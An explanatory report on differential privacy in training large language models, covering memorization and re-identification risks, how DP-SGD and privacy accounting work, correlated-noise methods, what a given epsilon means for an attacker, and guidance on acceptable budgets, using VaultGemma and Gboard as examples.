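# Differential privacy in training large models on user data: what the guarantee covers, what it does not, and the utility cost

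## What does differential privacy promise about a person's data?

A procedure that computes something from personal data is differentially private (DP) if it gives nearly the same range of results, with nearly the same probabilities, whether or not any one person's data is included. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith, 2006) introduced the definition for a trusted organisation that holds a table of sensitive records and answers statistical questions about it. Companies including Apple, Google, Meta and LinkedIn have since adopted DP, as has the US government for its 2020 census data, according to the textbook chapter *Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2025). When a developer trains a large model, the result is the model itself, and the personal data is whatever messages, documents or recordings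 the developer trains on. To make the training differentially private, the developer limits how much each contribution can change the model and adds random noise, which lowers the model's quality somewhat.

### Memorization, and why deleting names does not prevent it

A model trained on text learns general patterns, but it can also retain particular records. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a training sequence as memorized when a model gives it unusually high probability, a sign that the model's parameters encode information about that sequence. An attacker can use membership inference to try to tell whether a given record or person was in the training data, or extraction to get the model to output text or facts from that data. A failed extraction does not show that the model retained nothing about a record, because the model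 may encode a sequence that no prompt reliably makes it output.

Models are often trained on data that an organisation would never publish. *TRAP* (2026), a study of memorization during fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset), lists patient records, hiring files, student essays and support tickets. Training on private messages has already caused a scandal in South Korea, where the company Scatter Lab trained a chatbot called Iruda on about 9.4 billion sentences from the KakaoTalk conversations of some 600,000 people. The chatbot repeated parts of such conversations to its users. Fioretto and colleagues write that the company had first tried to remove identifying details. But according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, the country's regulator found that Scatter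 Lab took no steps to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers or addresses before training. Because Iruda was trained on raw messages, the case doesn't show whether deleting identifying details would have helped.

Most of the evidence on whether removing names protects people's privacy is discouraging. In the mid-1990s a Massachusetts agency released health records of state employees without names, addresses or social security numbers. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, obtained the voter roll of Cambridge and matched it to the health records by sex, zip code and date of birth, at a total cost of $20. Six people in Cambridge had the birth date of the governor, William Weld. Three of them were men, and of those only Weld lived in his zip code.

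Free text can give an attacker far more information than three columns of a table. In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran 12 anonymization tools on synthetic texts about people with realistic US demographics, then had a language model infer each person's attributes from what remained. The risk of re-identification was 44% where the original text gave identifiers in their standard form and 69% where it gave them in unusual forms. These are not rates for the whole population, because the people in the benchmark were deliberately chosen for attributes that make them stand out. *AgentDoxx* (2026) describes an earlier language-model pipeline that re-identified 9 of 33 scientists in a real interview dataset from the AI company Anthropic.

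All of those attackers could read the data. Someone who has only the trained model can still exploit what a scrubbing tool leaves behind, as Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) showed in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*. They fine-tuned two open models on 5,000 artificial patient records plus 100 planted ones, each of which ended in an invented drug name such as "Mabsartinib" and appeared between 1 and 64 times. When a filter first replaced names, phone numbers and addresses with placeholders, the models leaked the invented drug names about as readily as models trained on the unfiltered records. The filter had worked as intended, since a drug name is not an identifier, but a patient may want to keep a prescription private. Training with DP limited the leakage but made the models substantially less capable.

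Pseudonyms have a similar weakness. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted dialogues under random usernames into the training data for *Hubble*, a set of models built for memorization research. They chose dialogues because their early experiments had shown that even small models trained on chat histories reveal the speakers' personas. Federated learning, in which many devices or organisations train a common model by sharing only model parameters and keeping their data where it is, does not help much either because, as *TRAP* points out, the parameters carry the memorized values.

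### A comparison of two worlds

Deleting names requires somebody to decide in advance which details are dangerous. Differential privacy avoids that decision by comparing two hypothetical training runs that use the same procedure, one on a dataset that includes Alice's messages and the other on the same dataset without them. It guarantees that any given model, or any model with a particular flaw, is almost as likely to come out of one run as the other. Anything an attacker manages to do with the model would therefore have been almost as likely if Alice had not contributed her messages.

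This is weaker than a promise that nobody will learn anything about Alice, and Dwork and colleagues explain in the journal version of their paper why it has to be. Suppose an attacker knows that Alice smokes, and a medical study finds that smoking goes with lung disease. The attacker concludes that Alice is at high risk, but would have concluded the same without her record in the study, because the finding would have been the same. On this view, Alice may be harmed, for instance by an insurer, but the harm does not come from the use of her data. A study could not rule out such conclusions and still teach people about smoking.

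The comparison only makes sense if the procedure involves chance. Fioretto and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional company of 25 employees that announces an average salary of $500,000, then hires Rick and announces a new average of $505,000. Neither average reveals Rick's salary by itself, but anyone whoks both can calculate that he earns 26 × 505,000 − 25 × 500,000 = $630,000. If the company had added random noise to both averages, nobody could tell how much of the change was due to Rick and how much to the noise. No deterministic procedure can satisfy DP unless its output is the same for every input.

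### The inequality

In the form that most work on large models uses, a randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the whole training run, which takes in a dataset and puts out a model. D and D′ are the datasets in the two worlds, one with Alice's data and one without. S can be any set of outputs, such as all the models that complete "Alice's phone number is" correctly. Pr is the probability over M's random choices alone. The definition makes no assumption about where the data came from or how typical it is. Because the inequality holds for every pair, it also holds with D and D′ swapped, so it limits how much Alice's data can lower a probability as well as how much it can raise one.

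The privacy budget is written ε (epsilon). With δ set to zero, no outcome can be more than e^ε times as likely with a person's data as without it, or the reverse. At ε = 0 the probabilities are identical, so the model has learned nothing from anyone's data. For small values e^ε is close to 1 + ε, so a budget of 0.1 lets the probability of an outcome differ by roughly 10%. A larger budget gives a weaker guarantee, and how large it can be while still offering worthwhile protection is disputed.

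Delta (δ) was added to the original definition in a second 2006 paper by Dwork and other co-authors. It allows the probability of an outcome to exceed the ε bound by up to δ. People often read δ as the chance that the guarantee fails, which Fioretto and colleagues call closely related but not exactly equivalent. δ has to be tiny because the definition permits, even with ε = 0, a procedure that publishes each person's full record with probability δ and otherwise publishes nothing about that person. In a dataset of a million people, a δ of one in a million would expose one person on average. Dwork and colleagues reject this "lottery" philosophy, and the usual advice is to keep δ far below one divided by the number of records.

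"Neighbouring" has two common meanings. Under the add/remove convention, D′ is D with one record added or removed. Under replace-one, the two datasets are the same size and differ in the contents of one record. Replacing a record is equivalent to removing one and adding another, so a budget of ε under add/remove can become as much as 2ε under replace-one, and two published budgets can't be compared without knowing which convention each uses. A record can be defined as a passage, a document or everything one person wrote, and this separate choice greatly affects how well each person is protected.

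### A worked example: randomised response

The simplest procedure that satisfies the definition, now known as randomised response, predates the definition. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 as a way to ask people embarrassing yes/no questions. Suppose the question is "Have you ever cheated on your taxes?" Each respondent flips a coin in private. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. If it lands heads, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is.

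A person who has cheated says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. A person who has not says "yes" only when both flips come up heads, which has probability 1/4, so a "yes" does not prove that someone cheated. A cheater is three times as likely as a non-cheater to say "yes", and a non-cheater is three times as likely as a cheater to say "no". So e^ε = 3, which gives ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.10, with δ = 0. This uses the replace-one definition of neighbours, in which the same people take part but one person's true answer differs.

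The analyst can still estimate how many respondents cheated. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 have. The expected number of "yes" answers is 3/4 × 300 + 1/4 × 700 = 400. The analyst knows the coin flips would produce about 250 "yes" answers if nobody had cheated, so she subtracts 250 and doubles the remaining 150 to get 300. In a real survey, the randomness that protects respondents would throw the estimate off by some tens of people in either direction.

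Changing the coin's bias changes the privacy budget. For a budget of ε, a respondent must give the true answer with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1). For ε = 0.1 that is about 52.5%, hardly better than a fair coin, so the analyst needs many more respondents to get a useful estimate.

### What follows from the definition

Nothing anyone does with the output of a DP procedure can weaken the guarantee, as long as they do not go back to the original data. This post-processing property holds because any final result corresponds to some set of outputs that would lead to it, and the inequality already covers every set of outputs. Users can therefore prompt a model in any way, and the developer can compress it, publish its parameters or fine-tune it on unrelated data, without using more of the privacy budget for Alice's messages. Fine-tuning the model on those messages again would use more of that budget.

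Composition describes how privacy losses add up. If one procedure has the budget (ε₁, δ₁) and another (ε₂, δ₂), then releasing both results uses a budget of at most (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂). *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states the rule for any number of procedures. Two hospitals with some patients in common can each publish a study with budget ε, without consulting each other, and a patient of both still has a guarantee of 2ε. Older methods lack this property. For example, k-anonymity coarsens the records until each looks the same as at least k − 1 others, but two tables that are each 4-anonymous can together single out the one person who appears in both. Composition also makes DP usable for training, which consists of a long series of small computations on the data. Google's VaultGemma, a language model with a billion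 parameters, was trained with 100,000 of them (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025, *VaultGemma*). Simply adding the budgets over that many steps would give a total too large to be useful, so developers use more careful methods to calculate the overall privacy loss.

Finally, the guarantee does not depend on what the attacker knows. The Massachusetts agency's data was safe only as long as nobody matched it against the voter roll. Under DP, the bound on what Alice's record adds stays the same even if the attacker has unlimited computing power, knows every other record in the dataset, and obtains more data ten years later. This is because the inequality holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including the pair this attacker is trying to tell apart.

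### Who adds the noise

In randomised response, each person adds noise to their answer before giving it, so the surveyor never sees the truth. This is local DP. In central DP, a trusted party collects the true data, computes the result and adds noise to it. Dwork and colleagues mention browser statistics and the detection of trending behaviour as early uses of local DP. It is attractive because a dishonest or careless collector can leak only noisy answers.

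Randomised response is less accurate than having a trusted surveyor add noise to the total. In the tax survey, with the same budget of ln 3, a trusted surveyor could count the true "yes" answers and add one random number from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero and has a sharp peak there. One person changes the count by at most one, so the noise needs a standard deviation of only about 1.3 people, however large the survey. With randomised response, everyone's coin flips add to the error, so the standard deviation of the estimate is about 27 people for 1,000 respondents and about 870 for a million. The gap grows with the square root of the number of participants.

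Local DP adds much more noise than central DP when training a large model. At each training step, VaultGemma's trainers combined the proposed parameter changes from about 518,000 text sequences and added noise to the total. Adding noise of that size to each sequence's changes instead would have made the total noise about 720 times as large (the square root of 518,000), leaving little of the signal. A central trainer can also examine the raw data when choosing a method, which is hard or impossible under local DP. For these reasons, large-model training generally uses central DP. People must therefore trust the trainer to guard their data and add the noise correctly. DP limits what someone can learn from the finished model, but it doesn't protect Alice's original messages if someone breaks into the trainer's servers.

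## How is a large model trained with differential privacy?

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which limits each record's influence at every step of training and adds noise to obscure it. Google used it for the whole of VaultGemma's training. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues presented the algorithm in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), where they also explained why they didn't just add noise to the finished parameters. That would work in principle, but the noise would have to cover the most that any one record could have changed those parameters. Nobody knows a useful upper limit on that change for a neural network, and noise sized for the worst imaginable case would ruin the model.

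In ordinary training, a loss function measures how badly the model predicts a record. The gradient of the loss is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The trainer averages the gradients over a batch of records, moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction, and repeats this with the next batch.

### One step of DP-SGD

Suppose the dataset has N records and the trainer wants about B of them in each batch. One step then goes as follows:

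1. Put each record in the batch with probability q = B/N, independently of the others.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. Clip the gradients: scale any that is longer than a fixed limit C down to length C, and leave the rest alone.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. For every coordinate of the sum, draw a Gaussian random number with mean zero and standard deviation σC, and add it.
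6. Divide the result by B and move the parameters a small distance against it.

As a formula,

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · (1/B) · ( Σᵢ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + zₜ )

Here θₜ stands for the parameters at step t, η for the learning rate (how far each step moves), gᵢ for the gradient of record i, ‖gᵢ‖ for its length, and zₜ for the noise. The sum runs over the records in the batch.

Clipping lets the trainer calculate how much noise is enough, because adding or removing Alice's record changes the sum by a vector no longer than C, however strange the record is. Many developers also clip gradients in ordinary training to keep it stable, but they can usually clip the average of the batch. Private training must clip each gradient before combining them, because one enormous gradient could otherwise decide the direction of the average. Clipping affects more than outliers. For *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private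 Language Models* (2025), McKenna, Huang and colleagues set C to 1 and checked that this shortened most of the gradients, as earlier work recommends.

The noise hides the influence that remains after clipping. Suppose an attacker knows that Alice's record, if it exists, was in this batch, and knows everyone else's gradients. He can subtract those, leaving either noise alone or noise plus Alice's clipped gradient. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) shows that his task is no easier than guessing whether a number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on 1/σ, both with a standard deviation of 1. At σ = 4 the two curves overlap almost entirely, and at σ = 0.25 they barely overlap. The value of C doesn't matter here, because doubling it doubles both Alice's possible influence and the noise. The noise multiplier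 σ therefore determines the privacy of a step. Under the replace-one convention, the sum can change by 2C, so the same protection requires twice the noise.

The trainer has to divide by the expected batch size B, not the number of records drawn, as Chua, Kumar and colleagues point out in *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024). The number drawn depends on whether Alice's record is there. Everything in the step after the noise is added is post-processing and uses no privacy budget. The trainer can therefore feed the noisy average to a more elaborate update rule, such as Adam, and can even publish the model after every step.

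### Why the batches have to be random

Sampling strengthens the guarantee, an effect called amplification by sampling. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) attributes this to the fact that a record can affect only the steps for which the trainer draws it, and the attacker does not know which steps those are. Suppose a step has a privacy budget of ε for someone whose record is certain to be in the batch. If her record is instead drawn with probability q, it has no effect on the outcome with probability 1 − q, and otherwise makes any outcome at most e^ε times as likely. Her budget for the step is therefore ln(1 − q + q·e^ε), which is close to qε when ε is small. The trainer can also use the effect to add less noise. In *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling*, Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2021) put the reduction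 at a factor of about q.

VaultGemma depends heavily on this effect. Its dataset of 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) makes about 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens, so each sequence had roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in any given batch. Over 100,000 steps, the trainers used each sequence about four times on average. If an attacker knew that Alice's sequence was in one particular batch, that step alone would have an ε of about 11, but the published ε for all 100,000 steps together is 2. Apart from the published settings and the final ε, the figures in this paragraph are this report's own calculations.

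### Adding up the steps

Calculating the total ε and δ of a training run is called privacy accounting. Abadi and colleagues give an example in which each batch holds 1% of the data, σ is 4, δ is 10⁻⁵ and training takes 10,000 steps. Adding up the budgets of the steps gives an ε of more than 200, by a rough calculation. The best general theorem available in 2016 gave 9.34. Abadi and colleagues used a new method, the moments accountant, to prove that the same run had an ε of about 1.26.

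The improvement comes from treating the privacy loss as a random quantity. For a given outcome, the loss is the logarithm of how much more likely that outcome was with Alice's record than without it. ε is a limit that the loss almost never exceeds. In most steps the loss is far below this limit, and it can be negative, when the noise happens to produce an outcome that was more likely without her record. Losses from different steps therefore partly cancel, and for suitable settings the total grows with the square root of the number of steps.

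The moments accountant is now a special case of Rényi accounting. If P is the distribution of outputs with Alice's record and Q the distribution without it, a Rényi accountant computes, for a chosen number α greater than 1,

D_α = 1/(α − 1) · log E[(P/Q)^α]

where E is the average over outputs drawn from Q. It repeats the calculation with P and Q exchanged. These quantities add up exactly from step to step, which makes them convenient. At the end the accountant converts the total to an ordinary budget, in the simplest version by adding log(1/δ)/(α − 1), and picks the α that gives the smallest ε. The conversion wastes some privacy, because a single average of this kind does not describe the whole distribution of losses.

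Privacy-loss-distribution (PLD) accountants avoid that waste by keeping a numerical approximation of the whole distribution and combining it across steps. VaultGemma's developers used one. The tighter calculation lets developers report a smaller ε for the same training run or reach the same ε with less noise.

PLD accountants usually give tighter bounds than Rényi accountants, but Bok (2026), in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, found an exception. Every accountant works from a pair of worst-case distributions, which represent the most revealing dataset possible. A PLD accountant must use one pair for all values of ε, while a Rényi accountant can use a different pair for each α. When all batches have the same size and the guarantee uses the replace-one convention, the PLD accountant's pair has to combine two different worst cases, which can overstate the privacy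 loss. Bok's new Rényi bound gives a smaller ε in a range of settings, though not all.

### How much noise VaultGemma received

VaultGemma was trained with a noise multiplier of 0.614 and an expected batch size of 517,989 sequences. The following calculation is again the author's, with C set to 1.

The noise on each coordinate of the averaged gradient has a standard deviation of 0.614 / 517,989, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. For a model with a billion parameters, the whole noise vector has a length of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ × √(10⁹), or roughly 0.04. The average of the clipped gradients has a length of at most 1, and is usually shorter because gradients from different records point in different directions. Noise of length 0.04 is small enough for the model to still learn from the gradient. With the same σ and a batch of 1,024, however, the noise vector would have a length of about 19, at least 19 times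 that of the averaged gradient, and the model would learn almost nothing from each step. A smaller batch also means a smaller q, which would have let the trainers lower σ a little, but not by the roughly 500-fold needed to offset the smaller batch.

Before the division by the batch size, the noise vector has a length of about 19,000, while Alice's gradient has a length of at most 1. But an attacker who knows the direction of her gradient can ignore the noise in every other direction, and the noise along hers has a standard deviation of only 0.614. The privacy calculation therefore does not involve the number of parameters, although the damage to learning does depend on it.

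McKenna and colleagues call the noise on the averaged gradient the noise-batch ratio, which is σ/B when C is 1. They treat σ as the number that governs privacy and the ratio as the better guide to how well the model will learn. While the batch is a tiny share of the data, enlarging it lowers the ratio almost in proportion, because σ hardly has to rise. With larger batches, σ has to rise more. Abadi and colleagues showed that it is enough for σ to grow in proportion to q·√(T·log(1/δ))/ε, where T is the number of steps. Since q is B/N, dividing by B gives a noise-batch ratio proportional to √(T·log(1/δ))/(N·ε), which does not depend on B. In that range a bigger batch no longer lowers the ratio, and the trainer needs more records, a larger ε or fewer steps. Scaling laws, which belong with the costs of DP, address how best to divide a fixed amount of computing between these.

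### The engineering burdens

Ordinary training software computes only the average gradient for a batch, which takes much less memory than storing a gradient for each record. A single gradient for a billion-parameter model takes up about 4 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, so half a million of them would take up about two petabytes. *JAX-Privacy* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) describes the software library behind VaultGemma's clipping and noise. Because handling records one at a time leaves the processors mostly idle and handling them all at once exhausts the memory, the library handles a few at a time and keeps only the running sum of clipped gradients. On one consumer graphics card, small transformers (the type of network behind language models) trained at 62% to 75% of the speed of ordinary training. An alternative called ghost clipping computes the length of each gradient without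 storing the gradient, but programmers have to adapt it to each type of network layer, and it usually needs two backward passes.

VaultGemma's trainers used 2,048 of Google's TPU chips, and each chip processed four sequences at a time, 64 times before each update. They also cut the training sequences to 1,024 tokens, which freed computing power for larger batches. Privacy accounting depends on the number of sequences in a batch, not their length.

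Poisson subsampling, in which the trainer draws each record at random and independently, produces batches of different sizes. TPUs need inputs of a fixed size, and other systems may have to recompile the training program whenever the size changes. Random access to a dataset too big for memory is also slow. Most developers therefore shuffle the data, go through it in equal batches, and report an ε calculated as if they had used Poisson subsampling. In 2016, Abadi and colleagues also shuffled the data but assumed independent draws "for ease of analysis".

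Shuffling and Poisson subsampling give different guarantees. With shuffling, each record appears exactly once in each pass through the data, so anything an attacker learns about one batch is also evidence about the others. Nobody has worked out the exact guarantee for shuffling, but Chua and colleagues proved that it can be considerably weaker than the guarantee for Poisson subsampling. They also trained models to predict clicks on a dataset of about 46 million online ads. With equal noise, the two methods gave about equally good models. With at least the extra noise that the proof requires for shuffling, shuffling gave worse models than Poisson subsampling at small ε and slightly better ones at large ε. A published ε for a model trained on shuffled data may therefore be too low if the developer used Poisson accounting.

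Chua and colleagues' remedy is truncated Poisson subsampling. The trainer draws records independently, pads a batch that is too small with dummy records that have no effect, and drops randomly chosen records from one that is too large. The accountant adds a small amount to δ for the chance of an oversized batch. *VaultGemma* describes a version that draws the batches while the data is loading, with padding below 2% of the batch. The chip figures above imply room for 524,288 sequences, nearly nine standard deviations more than the expected 517,989, so the trainers would almost never have had to drop any. Because the draws are independent, some data goes unused. With an average of four uses per sequence, about 2% of the sequences would never have been in a batch.

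Mistakes in private training are hard to notice. In ordinary training a bug tends to make the model worse, but if a programmer accidentally leaves out some of the noise, the model trains smoothly and performs better than it would with all of it. *JAX-Privacy* therefore includes tools for planting artificial records and checking that they do not leak more than the stated ε allows.

### Noise that partly cancels itself

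Some developers cannot draw random batches. In federated learning on phones, the developer clips each phone's change to the model as a single contribution. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that a phone can take part only when it meets conditions such as charging and having an unmetered connection. The server has to use whichever phones are available, and that varies with the time of day, so the developer cannot reliably determine the sampling probability q.

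Kairouz and colleagues designed an alternative to DP-SGD called DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader), whose guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the order of the records. The method uses the fact that the model at each step depends on the sum of all the gradients so far. DP-SGD adds fresh noise at every step, so after 1,024 steps the sum contains 1,024 independent noise terms, with a combined standard deviation √1,024 = 32 times that of one step.

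DP-FTRL instead adds noise to blocks of steps: one noise value for each single step, one for each pair, one for each group of four, and so on up to all 1,024. The trainer can build any running total from at most ten blocks. Each gradient belongs to 11 blocks, so the noise on each block has to be √11 times as large. If each record is used only once, the combined noise is then at most √10 × √11, or about 10.5, times that of one unamplified DP-SGD step. In tests on image and text data, Kairouz and colleagues got better models from DP-FTRL than from DP-SGD without amplification at every privacy level. At moderate to large ε, DP-FTRL also beat DP-SGD with amplification. The first published comparison had an error in its privacy accounting for several passes through the data, because it overlooked that one user can contribute to the same block more than once. The correction raised the ε at which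 DP-FTRL overtakes amplified DP-SGD when there are many passes.

The block scheme is one way of correlating noise across steps, and matrix factorisation covers the general case. Write the gradients of all steps as the rows of a matrix G, and let A be the matrix that turns them into running totals, with ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it. The trainer splits A into a product BC and releases

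B(CG + Z) = AG + BZ

where Z is independent Gaussian noise. The largest column of C determines how much noise privacy requires, and B determines how much of it ends up in the totals. Plain DP-SGD is the case in which C is the identity matrix. *Gradient Descent with Linearly Correlated Noise* (2023) credits the matrix method with both including and improving on the original DP-FTRL.

Pillutla and colleagues explain the benefit with a simple member of this family. At each step the trainer adds new noise and subtracts a fraction λ of the previous step's noise. An attacker who adds up several steps also benefits from the cancellation, so the new noise has to be larger, by a factor of about seven for 10,000 steps and λ = 0.99. Even so, the final total is off by about 10 units, compared with about 100 for independent noise. Individual gradients become noisier, but this matters less because the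 model depends on the totals. In a simulated run of 40 steps with an optimised matrix, the average error rose from 1.10 to 1.70 for single gradients and fell from 6.02 to 2.34 for running totals.

*Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* (Choquette-Choo, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023) proves that correlated noise has an advantage over DP-SGD for linear regression. It also gives a formula for nearly optimal correlations, so developers can avoid an optimisation that requires computation proportional to the cube of the number of steps. Correlated noise still takes extra memory, because the trainer has to keep or recreate earlier noise, and for a large model each step's noise is as big as the model.

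Training with correlated noise doesn't need random sampling, but it does need a limit on how often each phone takes part. The guarantee gets weaker the more often a phone takes part, and stronger the more steps lie between its turns. Google's keyboard team therefore put a timer on each phone that keeps it out of training for a set period after it contributes. In the company's newer system, phones upload encrypted data in advance and the training program decides when to use each upload. Daly, Xiao and colleagues explain in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) that the operator can still see which uploads go into each round, so the system's guarantee cannot yet rely on amplification by sampling and the system still uses matrix factorisation.

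## What does a given epsilon mean?

Suppose an attacker suspects that Alice's messages were in the training data. He examines the finished model and revises his suspicion. By Bayes' rule, his new odds are his old odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio: the probability of getting this model with Alice's messages, divided by the probability of getting it without them. Differential privacy limits that ratio. Leaving δ aside,

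odds after seeing the model ≤ e^ε × odds before

A 50% suspicion means odds of 1 to 1, and a 1% suspicion means odds of 1 to 99. At ε = 2, these odds can rise by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 7.39. The 50% suspicion can therefore rise to odds of 7.39 to 1, or 88%, and the 1% suspicion to odds of 7.39 to 99, or about 7%. The odds can also fall by at most the same factor, so a 50% suspicion can't drop below about 12%.

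| ε | e^ε | Highest certainty from a 50% suspicion | Highest certainty from a 1% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 98% | 36% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

The same multiplication applies to guessing a secret. An attacker with one guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a random four-digit PIN, and training a model on the PIN at ε = 8 can raise that to about 30%. For a random ten-digit number, the chance stays below 1 in 3 million. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) proves that such a limit holds however the attacker prompts the model. With δ = 0, the attacker's chance of success with m guesses stays below τ (for τ up to one half) if the secret has at least ε·log₂e + log₂(m/τ) bits of unpredictability. At ε = 8, keeping the chance below 1%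 for a single guess takes about 18 bits, slightly fewer than a random six-digit code has. Anything the attacker can learn about the secret from other documents reduces its unpredictability.

### The limit as error rates

Researchers usually describe a membership inference attack by two error rates. Its true-positive rate is the share of members that it correctly identifies, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly identifies as members. Let S be the set of models that would lead the attacker to answer "Alice was in the data". The definition of DP then gives, directly,

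true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

At ε = 2, an attack that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 non-members as members can correctly identify at most about 0.7% of members. At ε = 8 and the same false-positive rate, this bound exceeds 100%, so it doesn't limit the attack. The bound becomes meaningful only at much lower false-positive rates. For example, an attack that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 non-members can identify at most about 30% of members.

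### Why real training usually gives attackers less

The bound has to hold even for the most revealing dataset possible, an attacker who knows every other record, and the model that reveals the most about the remaining record out of all those training could produce. Some procedures reach this bound, such as randomised response, where at ε = 8 each person gives the true answer 99.97% of the time, the same figure as in the table.

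With Gaussian noise, a training run's ε describes only the rare outcomes that reveal most about Alice. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *(ε, δ) Considered Harmful*, therefore want developers to report μ instead. This measure, called Gaussian DP, extends the bell-curve comparison for one DP-SGD step to the whole run, with the second curve centred on μ rather than 1/σ.

In their conversion table, ε = 8 with δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to μ = 1.67. For two such curves, an attacker who starts from even odds guesses correctly at most 80% of the time, compared with 99.97% under the ε bound. If Alice's data is in the training set, the median outcome multiplies the attacker's odds that it is there by about 4, which raises a 1% suspicion to about 4%. Fewer than one run in 20,000 multiplies those odds by more than 2,981. Che and colleagues give general formulas for the largest possible gap between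 the true-positive and false-positive rates. It is tanh(ε/2) given only ε (with δ = 0), and 2Φ(μ/2) − 1 under Gaussian DP, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In this example, the gap is 99.9 percentage points by the first formula and 60 by the second.

Gomez and colleagues recalculated the privacy guarantee of a published DP-SGD run, an image classifier with a reported ε of 8, and found μ = 1.307, which limits an attacker to 74% correct guesses. In their table, that μ corresponds to an ε of about 6, which suggests that the original accounting overstated ε.

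One rule of thumb is that the Gaussian description fits DP-SGD well if the noise multiplier is at least 2 and training lasts at least 400 steps. VaultGemma's multiplier of 0.614 is outside that range. A correctly calculated μ would still be a valid limit on what an attacker can learn, but it might overstate how much that is.

### Choosing δ, and converting from zCDP

A training run has a curve of valid (ε, δ) pairs, so the developer picks a δ and reports the corresponding ε. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) suggests a δ of 1/n^1.1, where n is the number of privacy units in the dataset. If the units are a million people, δ is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The paper recommends a small δ even though DP-SGD doesn't fail catastrophically, unlike a procedure that sometimes publishes whole records.

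The reported ε depends on the choice of δ, so comparing values of ε at different δ can give the wrong answer about which mechanism protects people better. According to Gomez and colleagues, Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ protects people better than Gaussian noise with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), a study of US census methods, warns that δ has no direct interpretation and that people often misinterpret it.

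Some developers report their budget in zero-concentrated DP (zCDP) instead, which needs no δ. A procedure satisfies ρ-zCDP if the Rényi divergence D_α between the two worlds is at most ρα for every α greater than 1. Converting ρ to an ordinary budget takes the same steps as in Rényi accounting: add ln(1/δ)/(α − 1) to ρα and pick the best α, which here is 1 + √(ln(1/δ)/ρ). The result is

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

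Daly and colleagues, for example, compare two versions of Google's keyboard model, with ρ = 0.641 and ρ = 0.215. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰ these convert to ε of about 8.3 and 4.7, and at δ = 10⁻⁵ to about 6.1 and 3.4. A threefold cut in ρ doesn't even halve ε, because ε grows roughly with the square root of ρ. The formula is also slightly pessimistic. Damien Desfontaines, a privacy researcher who keeps a list of real-world DP deployments, switched to a tighter conversion and saw several of the listed values of ε fall, as he writes in *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*

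### Guidance on acceptable values

The theoretical literature recommends an ε below 1, but practitioners use larger values, according to Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*. For machine learning, Ponomareva and colleagues propose three tiers:

- ε up to 1 gives a strong formal guarantee, but often makes large models much worse.
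- ε up to 10 gives a "reasonable" level of anonymization for many applications.
- ε above 10 gives a weak formal guarantee or none. The developer may need other evidence before releasing the model, such as tests with simulated attacks, or may have to remove sensitive data before training.

These tiers assume that the guarantee covers everything one person contributed, or that each person contributed only one example. VaultGemma's ε of 2 covers a single training sequence, so it doesn't belong in the middle tier unless each person wrote at most one sequence.

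The limit of 10 reflects usefulness more than privacy. Ponomareva and colleagues call values around 10 a "sweet spot" at which complex models still perform acceptably. They also acknowledge that e^10 is about 22,000, that such a guarantee might seem dubious, and that experts have reached no consensus.

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued the final version of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help organisations judge vendors' privacy claims consistently. According to *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a summary by the compliance company Captain Compliance, the guidelines warn that an ε above about 10 may not protect people meaningfully, especially outliers. They treat the choice of ε as an open research question and encourage organisations to publish the values they use.

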